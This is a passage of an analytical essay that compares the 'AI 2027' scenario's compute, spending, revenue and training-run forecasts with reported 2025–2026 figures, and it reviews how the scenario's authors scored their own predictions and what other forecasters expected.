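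One reply was that the labs lose money only because they do so much research. If funding ran out for all of them, they could all cut research without falling behind one another. The essayist answered that this might save the companies, but the forecast would still be wrong. OpenAI might not be profitable even if it did no research.

OpenAI would have lost about $700 million in the first quarter of 2026 even if it had spent nothing on research and development. Its revenue was $5.7 billion and serving customers cost $3.5 billion, which left $2.2 billion. The reported operating loss implies that sales, administration and other expenses came to $2.9 billion, on top of the $8.6 billion spent on research and development. The share of revenue left after serving customers was 39 per cent, up from 33 per cent a year earlier.

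The prediction about fundraising was wrong. Within a year, OpenAI had agreed to a $122 billion round, about four-fifths of the venture capital total that the essayist had treated as a practical ceiling. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May 2026 and about $119.5 billion in its November listing. Most of OpenAI's money came from its suppliers rather than ordinary venture capital, which fits the essayist's picture. Amazon and Nvidia put in $80 billion of the $122 billion.

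OpenAI has also not cut its research so far. Its cash and securities rose from $40 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $73 billion at the end of March 2026. Allowing for the cash it burned that quarter, about $37 billion came in. Much of the spring round had apparently not yet been received in cash, so the company probably has more money available than its March balance shows.

The essayist's deadline was 2027, though, and the argument looks stronger in the last weeks of 2026 than it did in the summer. OpenAI's revenue has stalled, and it expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. If sales do not recover, it will have to raise more money, spend less or persuade its suppliers to wait. The scenario's defenders had expected investment to continue if very capable AI seemed close, and they were right about 2026. Anthropic's accounts show that sales can also grow until they cover the research,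 a possibility the essayist had largely ruled out.

### Training runs

The scenario measures the size of a training run in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. OpenBrain uses 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train Agent-1 and 2 × 10²⁸ to train Agent-2. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵.

Dean's figure for Agent-1 follows from the size of OpenBrain's fleet. During the run, the world has 18 million H100e on average. OpenBrain uses 9 per cent of them and puts 40 per cent of its share into training:

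18 million × 0.09 × 0.40 ≈ 650,000 H100e.

Each H100e can do 10¹⁵ operations a second. The run lasts eight months, or about 2.1 × 10⁷ seconds, and in practice the chips reach about 30 per cent of their top speed:

650,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 2.1 × 10⁷ ≈ 4 × 10²⁷.

The training forecast is the computing power forecast plus the assumption that a lab uses well over a third of its chips for training and concentrates those chips on one model at a time.

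This assumption is far off for Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. His fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish added that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that some had used far fewer operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure covers both the initial training on text and the later reinforcement learning, as a discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes. Dean's totals also include both stages. Agent-1 therefore used at least 40 times as much training compute as most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and Agent-2 at least 200 times as much.

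Anthropic could easily have afforded larger runs. At Dean's 30 per cent of top speed, one H100e does about 9.5 × 10²¹ operations in a year, so 10²⁶ operations take about 10,600 H100e running for a year. His breakdown puts the cost of each at $12,500 for 2025 and $7,500 for 2026, so the run would cost $80 million to $130 million. Anthropic spent about $9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. It could have finished the run in four days with the million or so H100e it had at the end of 2025, if it could have used them all together.

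Anthropic has also done runs of this size before. Willison (2025) quotes a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Anthropic contacted Mollick after he published an article in early 2025 and told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Anthropic's compute spending has since multiplied, while most of its models have stayed below 10²⁶ operations.

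The disclosure covers only released models, and only "most" of those. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. The charts Kaplan published also include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the latest is markedly more capable than anything Anthropic has released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI has not given a comparable figure for its own training runs, and McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so OpenAI's runs could be much closer to the scenario's.

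For Anthropic at least, yearly spending is a very poor proxy for the size of a training run. Most of the money must go to other uses, such as serving customers, generating training data and running experiments to find better methods. Dean allocates 5 to 6 per cent of OpenBrain's computing power to experiments in 2025 and 2026, rising to 35 per cent at the end of 2027. Anthropic may have reached something like the late-2027 split early, but its total spending isn't enough to determine how it divides its chips.

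Anthropic's models may be keeping up with the scenario's despite smaller training runs. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which let a lab reach the same ability with less compute. AI 2027 predicted that algorithms would account for about half of AI progress, so it may have overestimated the training compute needed for a given level of ability. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs barely grow. Progress speeds up the same way in the scenario in 2027, when OpenBrain stops doing large initial training runs and uses its new chips for automated research.

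## Industry-wide spending on data centres

In Dean's forecast, the world spends $400 billion on AI data centres in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Actual spending was close to the forecast in 2025 but well above it in 2026, when estimates range from about $765 billion to $1 trillion. Some of the extra money has probably bought more chips than he forecast, but there is stronger evidence that it has paid for more expensive chips and the buildings to house them.

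### How the chip forecast works

Dean combines two growth rates. A given area of AI chip gets 1.35 times as powerful every year, and factories turn out 1.65 times as much chip area. Multiplying the two gives

1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.2,

which he rounds up to 2.25 times a year.

The first rate is a historical trend, which he checks against Nvidia's plans. He expects the standard chip of 2027, Nvidia's Rubin, to be six times as fast as the H100 but to contain 2.4 times as much silicon. Speed per unit of silicon area would therefore grow 2.5-fold over three years, or by a factor of about 1.36 a year.

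The second rate depends on the slowest part of the supply chain. The limits are advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the fast, stacked memory itself, which comes mainly from the Korean company SK Hynix. Silicon wafers are not a limit, because in 2023 AI chips took at most 3 per cent of the output of the two most advanced processes at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. Packaging and memory capacity had both grown 2.5 times in 2024, but suppliers were planning for only about 1.6 times a year after that. Dean expected them to exceed those plans and double capacity annually. He then divided by 1.2, because newer chips are harder to make, and arrived at roughly 1.65 times a year.

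| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area produced (in H100-sized chips) | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Computing power for the same area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Computing power produced | 5M H100e | 11M H100e | 25M H100e | 60M H100e |
| World stock at the end of the year | 8.5M H100e | 18M H100e | 40M H100e | 100M H100e |
| Hardware cost per H100e | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
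| Spending on AI data centres | $270B | $400B | $600B | $1T |

The scenario's plot affects this forecast only for 2027, where Dean raises his estimate of new chips' efficiency from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's because he expects AI to help labs design their own chips.

The bottom row covers buildings, cooling and power as well as hardware. The forecast's weakness is that its non-hardware spending does not keep up with the growth in power demand. Multiplying each year's chips by their cost gives $275 billion of hardware in 2025, $500 billion in 2026 and $900 billion in 2027. That leaves $125 billion for everything else in 2025 and $100 billion in each of the next two years. Yet the power the data centres need grows by 6 gigawatts in 2025, 14 in 2026 and 33 in 2027. Non-hardware spending per added megawatt therefore falls from about $21 million to $7 million and then $3 million.

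Real costs have risen instead. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), puts the cost of a traditional cloud data centre at roughly $10 million per megawatt and that of the next generation of AI data centres at $15 million to $20 million. At $15 million per megawatt, Dean's 14 gigawatts would cost $210 billion and his 33 gigawatts nearly $500 billion. At that price, his chip forecast would require about $710 billion of spending in 2026 and $1.4 trillion in 2027.

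### The $1 trillion on the scenario's website

The side panel's $1 trillion of "Global AI capex" for late 2026 is the cost of all the hardware in use, not a year's spending:

40 million H100e × $25,000 ≈ $1 trillion.

The $25,000 is an average over several years of purchases, since Dean's cost per H100e falls from $50,000 in 2023 to $20,000 in 2026.

The panel's smaller label, "cost of ownership of active compute", is ambiguous because other people use similar words for a yearly cost. Epoch AI, for example, puts the annual cost of owning an AI data centre at $8.5 million per megawatt, which covers running costs and a year's share of the purchase price. On that basis, the 38 gigawatts in the same panel would cost at most about $320 billion a year, so the $1 trillion only makes sense as a stock.

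A stock can fairly be compared with cumulative spending. Dean's yearly figures for data centres add up to $1.38 trillion from 2023 to 2026. *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), by the investment bank Goldman Sachs, estimates that the real total since 2022 will reach $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026, about 30 per cent more. About $1 trillion of that falls in 2026. The remaining $800 billion is close to Dean's total of $780 billion for 2023 to 2025, so nearly all of the difference comes from 2026.

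### What the four largest companies spent

When Dean wrote his forecast, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had already announced their budgets for 2025, and he used them to work out who would own the world's chips. All four companies spent more than they had announced. The outcomes below are from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, by Charles Fitzgerald, who has tracked these companies' capex for ten years. The latest guidance for 2026 is from his *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

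| Company | Announced for 2025 | Spent in 2025 | Difference | Guidance for 2026 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $100B | $134.7B | +35% | $220B |
| Microsoft | $80B | $118B | +48% | $170B |
| Alphabet | $75B | $91.5B | +22% | $195B–$205B |
| Meta | $65B | $72.2B | +11% | $135B–$145B |
| Total | $320B | $416B | +30% | $720B–$740B |

The size of the overshoot depends on how spending is counted. Platformonomics includes finance leases, which let a company acquire servers or buildings and pay for them over their useful life. Microsoft alone acquired $29 billion of equipment this way in 2025. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites a Bloomberg total of $359 billion for the same four companies, only 12 per cent above the announcements. The Microsoft comparison is also inexact, because the $80 billion it announced was for the financial year that ended in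 June 2025.

Dean estimated that AI servers would take 70 per cent of Microsoft's budget, 58 per cent of Alphabet's, 54 per cent of Meta's and 48 per cent of Amazon's, or $183 billion of the combined $320 billion. He added $30 billion for xAI, the company he was most wrong about. He expected xAI to go from 200,000 H100e to 1.5 million during 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it was using 600,000 to 700,000 at the end of the year. He was much closer on the larger companies. His figures imply that Alphabet would own about 4 million H100e and Meta 2.7 million, while Epoch AI estimates roughly 5 million and 2.3 million.

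The four companies' planned spending for 2026 grew during the year. In January it totalled a little over $640 billion, including an outside estimate for Microsoft. According to Fitzgerald, the companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, including over $210 billion in the third quarter. They need to spend between $205 billion and $225 billion in the fourth quarter to meet their guidance, which looks realistic.

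Microsoft's figure is harder to compare over time because its accounting changed. In April it expected to spend $190 billion in 2026, and in July it lowered this to about $175 billion without changing its plans. CFO Dive, a trade publication, explains that Microsoft had extended the expected life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. A 15-year lease counts as capex if it covers the building's whole expected life, because it is then close to a purchase. With a 25-year life, the same lease is closer to ordinary rent and is not counted. In October Microsoft cut its planned spending further, to $170 billion, because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Under the old accounting, the four companies' total for 2026 would be about $735 billion to $755 billion.

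Spending by the four is therefore growing by about 75 per cent in 2026. Dean forecast that world spending on AI data centres would grow by 50 per cent.

### From company budgets to AI spending

Dean forecast $400 billion of spending on AI data centres worldwide in 2025. The four American companies spent $416 billion that year, but this total includes everything they built or bought and leaves out all other companies, so the close match is partly a coincidence.

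Amazon is the clearest case of spending that has little to do with AI. Platformonomics calculates that Amazon's cloud division accounted for $96.5 billion of the company's capex in 2025, which leaves nearly $40 billion for warehouses, trucks and satellites. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, notes that the $220 billion for 2026 also includes robots and satellites. Alphabet's data centres also run Search and YouTube, and the company does not disclose how it divides the money.

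Goldman Sachs estimates AI spending by subtracting what the companies spent in 2022, on the view that AI accounts for nearly all of the increase since then. Subtracting the four companies' 2023 capex instead, which was $155 billion according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX*, leaves about $260 billion for AI in 2025 and $575 billion in 2026. This slightly understates AI spending because some of the 2023 capex went to AI. Even so, the four companies' AI spending in 2026 will come close to the $600 billion that Dean expected from the whole world.

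Their budgets also leave out spending by Oracle, CoreWeave, xAI and the Chinese technology companies, which all build AI data centres, and by outside investors. Meta owns only 20 per cent of large projects in Louisiana and Texas, and such investors are paying for the rest. Adding these companies and projects to the total could count leased machines twice.

The broader estimates for 2025 fall on both sides of Dean's $400 billion. UBS's *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex*, published in November 2025, put AI capex for the year at $423 billion. The research firm IDC put investment in AI infrastructure at $318 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*.

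For 2026, UBS expected $571 billion, slightly less than Dean. Forecasters who wrote later, with the companies' new budgets in front of them, came out much higher:

- Lee and Greenbaum arrive at $765 billion by adding up the chips, data centres and power supply that Nvidia's expected sales would require.
- PwC, using a model by Oxford Economics, gives roughly $800 billion for data centres of every kind in 46 countries and territories.
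- The market researcher Dell'Oro expects more than $1 trillion for data centres of every kind, according to BTW Media's *AI data centre capex tops $1tn despite weak returns*.
- Goldman Sachs gives $1 trillion for AI investment worldwide, of which $581 billion is in the United States.

The first of these is the closest match to Dean's definition, though it also includes new power plants. Goldman Sachs' estimate is broader because it adds the capex of "AI-exposed" companies in Asia, including Korean ones, so it presumably counts some of the factories that make memory chips. Dean counts data centres but not the factories that supply them. A reasonable range for 2026 is therefore $765 billion to $1 trillion, which is 28 to 67 per cent above his forecast. The top of the range equals his figure for 2027.

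The companies expect to increase their spending again in 2027. Amazon says it will spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet says its capex will "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion between them. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to rise from 0.9 to 1.3 per cent of the world's economic output, which would mean at least $1.4 trillion. Dean's chips would also cost $1.4 trillion if buildings were priced realistically.

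A shortage of cash may limit the companies' spending, although they can borrow. Over the twelve months to September 2026, the four had $62 billion of free cash flow, the money left from operations after capex, compared with $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in. Dean's model has no cash limit and assumes that someone will pay for every chip the suppliers can make.

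### A check from Nvidia's sales

Nvidia's data-centre revenue is a useful check because it includes what all buyers pay for its chips and excludes their spending on anything else they build. Dean estimates that Nvidia took in about $100 billion of the $180 billion that the world spent on AI chips in 2024.

For 2026, Lee and Greenbaum start from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Their other assumptions imply a figure of about $345 billion. They assume that a Rubin chip and its share of a server cost $80,500 and draw 3 kilowatts, or 3.6 with cooling. At that power, the chip's share of a data centre costs about $54,000 and its share of new power supply about $9,000. They also assume that 15 per cent of the space already exists. Chips and servers then make up about 60 per cent of the $765 billion total, or $460 billion, and Lee and Greenbaum assume that Nvidia supplies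 three-quarters of that.

Dean's forecast for 2026 includes $500 billion for hardware and $100 billion for buildings and power. On these assumptions, the world would spend slightly less than $500 billion on chips and servers and about $305 billion on buildings and power, so buildings and power would account for the entire excess over his forecast.

The result is sensitive to Nvidia's share of the market. Dean assumed that Nvidia supplied about 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives 65.5 per cent for the last quarter of 2025. If Nvidia's share of spending were only 60 per cent, its $345 billion would imply total hardware spending of $575 billion. But its share of spending should be larger than its share of computing power, because Google, its biggest rival, supplies itself at cost. In 2024, Google paid about $22,000 per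 H100e, mostly for its own chips, while companies that relied on Nvidia paid $37,000 or more.

The Wall Street forecasts also date from March 2026, before Amazon, Alphabet and Meta raised their budgets. The four companies' guidance rose by about 16 per cent between January and October, on Microsoft's old accounting. If hardware spending rose by the same percentage, the $460 billion would become roughly $530 billion, a little above Dean's figure. Most of the overshoot would still be in buildings and power.

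### How many chips the money bought

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, while Dean forecast a stock of 18 million. The difference is too small to be meaningful, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes most of its estimates as uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

The two counts also differ in method. Epoch AI compares chips by how many 8-bit operations they can do, while Dean's measure also accounts for the precision of each operation. Epoch AI keeps old chips in the total, while Dean retires them after about four years. Epoch AI has little data on chips sold before 2023, while Dean assumes there were already 2 million H100e by then. This may be why Epoch AI's stock starts lower. If that stock tripled to 20 million during 2025, it was just under 7 million at the end of 2024, compared with Dean's 8.5 million. By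 Epoch AI's count, the world added about 13 million H100e in 2025, compared with Dean's production forecast of 11 million.

No complete count exists yet for 2026, but the forecast of 40 million seems likely to be reached. Based on Voronoi's figures, manufacturers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, the total would reach 38 million by the end of 2026. If shipments grew by 10 per cent a quarter, it would reach 43 million. Epoch AI suggests that the stock will grow by a factor of two to three in 2026, to between 40 million and 60 million.

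The lower end of that range may be more likely. The compute forecast for *Europe 2031*, a scenario that builds on Dean's work, puts current growth at about 2.2 times a year, down from 3.4 times in the past. It predicts a further slowdown as the industry runs short of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Dean also expected chip factories to become the bottleneck, but only after 2027.

China has fewer chips than the AI Futures Project expected. In the scenario, it holds about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. According to the report in Chip Briefing, Chinese companies had roughly 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, or about 6 per cent of the chips sold. This excludes chips they rent abroad. *Europe 2031* gives China 5 per cent of the world's H100e but 11.5 per cent of its AI power capacity, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work.

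### How much power the chips need

The supplement's forecast was furthest off on power. Dean expected the world's AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and 29 gigawatts at the end of 2026. The scenario's side panel gives 38 gigawatts for 2026, without explaining the difference. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. By that measure, the world reached Dean's 2026 figure a year early.

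The number of chips explains hardly any of this difference. Epoch AI's estimate works out at about 1,500 watts per H100e, while Dean assumed 750. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling, and assumes that every chip runs at full power at once, including chips still waiting for installation. In its chip database, it describes the overhead as a factor of roughly two. With that lower factor, and only the 16 million H100e that Epoch AI thinks were probably running, the estimate falls to about 19 gigawatts, which is still a quarter more than Dean forecast.

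Electricity consumption gives a separate check. The research firm Gartner expects data centres to use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, according to BTW Media, and Tom's Hardware reports that AI servers will account for 31 per cent of this, or 175 terawatt-hours. Cooling will use another 195 terawatt-hours, of which AI's proportional share is about 92. AI's total is therefore 267 terawatt-hours, an average of about 30 gigawatts over the year. This average exceeds Dean's figure of 29 gigawatts, even though that figure was for peak demand at the very end of the year.

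### More compute or dearer compute

| Measure | Forecast for 2025 | Estimates for 2025 | Forecast for 2026 | Estimates for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI data centres | $400B | $318B–$423B | $600B | $765B–$1T |
| H100e added during the year | 11M | 13M | 25M | 20M–40M |
| Spending per H100e added | $36,000 | $24,000–$33,000 | $24,000 | $19,000–$50,000 |
| World stock at the end of the year | 18M H100e | 20M H100e | 40M H100e | 40M–60M H100e |
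| Power for AI data centres | 15 GW | 19–30 GW | 29 GW | about 30 GW (average over the year) |

In 2025, the world got slightly more computing power than Dean expected for about the same money. The comparison for 2026 depends on how fast the stock of chips grew. At Dean's price of $24,000 per H100e, including buildings, $765 billion would buy 32 million H100e and $1 trillion would buy 42 million. Adding 32 million would multiply the stock by 2.6, which is within Epoch AI's range of two to three, while adding 42 million would multiply it by 3.1, just above that range. If the world instead added 30 million, which corresponds to the middle of the range, it got 20 per cent more new computing power than Dean forecast and paid 6 to 39 per cent more per unit.

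Companies' accounts also suggest higher prices. Huamani (2026) reports in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its original $190 billion budget for 2026, or 13 per cent, to higher component prices. SiliconANGLE (2026) names memory chips in particular. If the rest of the industry faced the same increase, higher prices would add $100 billion to $130 billion to world spending in 2026.

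Realistic building costs add another $110 billion to Dean's forecast for the year. If the true total is $765 billion, these two items account for all of the $165 billion overshoot, leaving nothing for extra chips. If the total is $1 trillion, they account for about $240 billion of the $400 billion overshoot, and the rest could have gone on more chips or on the chip factories that Goldman Sachs seems to count.

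Some of the spending is on capacity for later years. About 35 per cent of what Alphabet spent on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on data centres, which it expects to use for 7 to 40 years. Buildings that companies paid for in 2026 will hold chips they buy in 2027 and after, so part of what looks like a higher price per chip is early payment for space that is still empty.

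## The authors' scoring of their 2025 predictions

On 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo scored the predictions that *AI 2027* made for 2025. They concluded that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while valuation was well behind it.

AI Futures Project gives each of 15 quantitative predictions a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means progress is matching the scenario's pace, 2 means it is twice as fast, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. The authors combine the multipliers within categories, such as compute, and then average across the categories. They explained in the comments on their post that their cutoff was the end of 2025, so the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in early 2026 did not count.

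### Reconstructing the revenue and valuation scores

The post explains what a multiplier means but not how to calculate one, and it gives no separate score for revenue. Lifland filled part of the gap that spring in a comment on Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI that had quoted a score of 80 per cent for lab revenue. He replied that the 80 per cent was the average of the scores for revenue and valuation, and that valuation had scored 44 per cent. Revenue must therefore have scored

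2 × 0.80 − 0.44 = 1.16.

A simple formula fits this. It divides the growth that happened by the growth that the scenario predicted, both in dollars:

multiplier = (actual − start) / (predicted − start).

OpenAI's run rate was around $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI, and about $20 billion a year later, when the scenario had $18 billion. This gives

(20 − 5.5) / (18 − 5.5) = 14.5 / 12.5 = 1.16.

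Valuation is harder to reproduce. OpenAI went from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in October. If the scenario's figure for the end of the year is $1 trillion, the formula gives 200/700, or 29 per cent. But Lifland's comments date the $1 trillion to April 2026. If OpenBrain's valuation grows at a steady percentage rate from $500 billion in June 2025 to $1 trillion the following April, it is about $758 billion in December, and

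(500 − 300) / (758 − 300) ≈ 0.44.

One formula can therefore produce both scores, but the second calculation needs an interpolation that the authors do not mention in the post. Comparing percentage growth, with $1 trillion at the end of 2025, also comes close, giving 42 per cent. The revenue calculation is probably the one the authors used, but the valuation score cannot be reproduced with confidence.

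Lifland's date also reduces OpenAI's shortfall at the end of 2025, when the company would have been worth about two-thirds as much as OpenBrain rather than half.

### What the 80 per cent hides

Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, but the low valuation score had pulled the average down, and *Second Thoughts* had wrongly taken the 80 per cent to mean that revenue was behind.

The two scores imply takeoff dates about two and a half years apart. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication. At 116 per cent of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 18 months, in October 2026. At 44 per cent, it would begin after 48 months, in spring 2029.

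A single deal can change the valuation score without any change in what AI can do, which weakens the case for averaging the valuation and revenue scores as if they were two noisy measurements of the same thing.

### The other results

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab's run rate | $18B | about $20B | 116% (implied) |
| Leading lab's valuation | $500B in June | $500B in October | 44% |
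| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 19% (by the formula above) |
| Coding time horizon | Two versions of the forecast | – | 104% or 66% |
| Speed-up of AI software research | – | Authors' estimate | 17% |
| Compute | Seven predictions | Mostly on pace | – |

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. The best score was 72 per cent when the scenario's authors made their forecast. They expected it to rise 13 points by the middle of 2025, but it rose only 2.5.

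An AI's coding time horizon is the length of the coding tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures it at 80 per cent reliability, among other levels. Progress on this measure was 104 per cent as fast as in a central run of the authors' April 2025 model, but only 66 per cent as fast as on their published graph, which contained an error. The authors think their newer model would have given a score between the two.

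The largest training run may be the exception among the compute predictions. The authors' best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, though they were very unsure. Anthropic's later disclosure about its training runs supports this guess, at least for Anthropic.

*Second Thoughts* treated research speed-up, which the AI 2027 authors call uplift, as the most important part of the forecast, and took the 17 per cent figure for it as a sign that AI was hardly speeding up its own development. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had grown at about the expected rate, but from a lower starting point. After the scenario came out, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, and the authors lowered their estimate of uplift for early 2025.

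Suppose AI is forecast to make research 1.3 times as fast at the start of a year and 1.6 times as fast at the end. If the true figures are 1.05 and 1.35, the gain is 0.3, as predicted. But measured from the mistaken starting point of 1.3, the gain is only 0.05, which gives a score of 17 per cent.

The authors were wrong about how useful AI was in April 2025, so some penalty is fair. But that error is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving, and a pace multiplier is a poor way to record it.

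The verdict on the qualitative predictions is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds. Lifland and Kokotajlo count the scenario's description of how companies train and instruct their models as correct, but admit that it was already true when they published it. One reader asked how predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly right when no real model could handle tasks as long as Agent-1 apparently could. The scenario's correct prediction that agents would be impressive but unreliable, expensive and slow to gain wide use is more informative.

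### Categories or individual predictions

Taken individually, the 15 multipliers have a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. The authors' category averages run from 58 to 66 per cent. They prefer the category averages because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which would otherwise make up nearly half of the result. They argue that most of their uncertainty is about what level of ability a given amount of compute will produce, and that they can track ability more directly.

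The fifteen scores have a mean of 75 per cent, but if the seven compute predictions average 100 per cent, the other eight average only 53 per cent. The direct average therefore looks better mainly because the labs bought about as many chips as Dean had forecast.

The case for grouping predictions into categories is stronger than the authors make it. The compute predictions overlap heavily, since Dean derived a lab's chips and spending from the same forecast of world supply. If a lab buys the expected number of chips, several predictions will tend to be right, and counting each separately gives one success too much weight. Anthropic's small training runs also support the authors' view that compute alone is a weak guide to ability.

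Weighting the categories equally creates a different problem, because it gives uplift, which nobody can observe directly, as much weight as compute, which is far easier to measure. If uplift is one of four or five equally weighted categories that average 65 per cent, leaving it out raises the average to between 77 and 81 per cent. The headline result therefore depends about as much on the revised starting point for uplift as on the weight given to compute.

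The authors did at least choose the method that made their forecast look worse.

### From 65 per cent to a date

To turn the multiplier into a forecast, the authors stretch the scenario's calendar. The takeoff starts about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. Dividing by 0.65 gives

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027,

33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or June 2029.

This matches the authors' published range of late 2027 to mid-2029. OpenBrain does not fully automate coding until March 2027, and counting from that month would move the start of the range to March 2028.

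The authors then allow for a slowdown, because they expect training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in the coming years than in 2025. They set up their forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, to give the stretched dates without a slowdown, then added the slowdown, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design, which would bring the dates forward.

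The choice of average also affects the projected takeoff date. Before any allowance for a slowdown, the takeoff would start in April 2028 at 58 per cent of the scenario's pace and in May 2027 at 84 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that a delay in 2025 will carry over in proportion to 2027. A commenter on *Second Thoughts* argued that the scenario's ordinary progress up to early 2027 and the sudden leap after it are separate stories, and that predicting the first correctly does not imply the second will happen. This objection is fair for the end date in particular, because no 2025 result tests how fast automated research would go. Lifland thinks evidence on the question will appear before AI reaches human level, though it will need careful interpretation. In February, he and Kokotajlo guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to tell with confidence whether a takeoff would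 begin in 2027.

### What other forecasters expected

A survey by AI Digest, a publication about AI trends, shows how difficult revenue was to predict. It asked for forecasts of the state of AI at the end of 2025, with five questions on benchmarks, four on OpenAI's risk ratings, one on revenue and one on public concern. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

The survey had 421 respondents, recruited mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and 317 of them answered the revenue question. Half expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and most of those with experience in the field had five years or less. They were not a representative sample of experts, and if anything they should have tended to expect too much of AI.

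Participants' median forecast for the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the actual figure. Only 58 per cent of the 111 valid revenue ranges contained it, the lowest share for any of the seven questions with ranges.

Part of the miss came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but the three companies' revenue grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

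Some participants may also have confused a run rate with a year's revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $18 billion in 2025, so $16 billion would have been a good forecast of the full-year figure. Epoch AI doubts that this confusion explains much, because the starting figure was a run rate and anyone who multiplied it would have forecast a run rate too. Of the 33 participants who explained their reasoning, nine clearly meant a run rate, two clearly meant full-year revenue, and the other 22 were ambiguous.

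*AI 2027* did much better than the survey. Its forecast of $18 billion for a single company was higher than the survey's median for three. By the formula above, starting from $6.4 billion, revenue grew 2.5 times as fast as the survey's median implied and 1.16 times as fast as the scenario implied. *AI 2027* did have the advantage of being completed later than some of the survey responses, which were submitted as early as December 2024. By March 2025, OpenAI's run rate had already reached about $8 billion.

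One participant's review on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes the same pattern, with forecasts that were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Across the whole survey, the benchmark forecasts were less one-sided. The median forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified (88 per cent, against an actual 81 per cent) but too low for a set of cybersecurity problems (62 per cent, against an actual 82 per cent).

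### Outside reviews

Other reviewers have judged the scenario more favourably, partly because they measured different things. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a review from the autumn after publication, called the SWE-bench prediction "remarkably close". It credited Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82 per cent at the end of September, three points short of the target and a month late. It also gave Opus 4.1 a score of 80 per cent in August, whereas the authors gave it 74.5. The higher figures presumably come from tests that allowed a model several attempts at each problem. Even so, "a month late" is generous, because the survey's official result for the end of December was 80.9 per cent, still below the 85 that the scenario had expected by the middle of the year.

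The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), run by someone in Hamburg with no connection to the authors, follows 53 predictions. AI agents gather the evidence and the tracker's owner approves each change of status. In April 2026 the results were as follows:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

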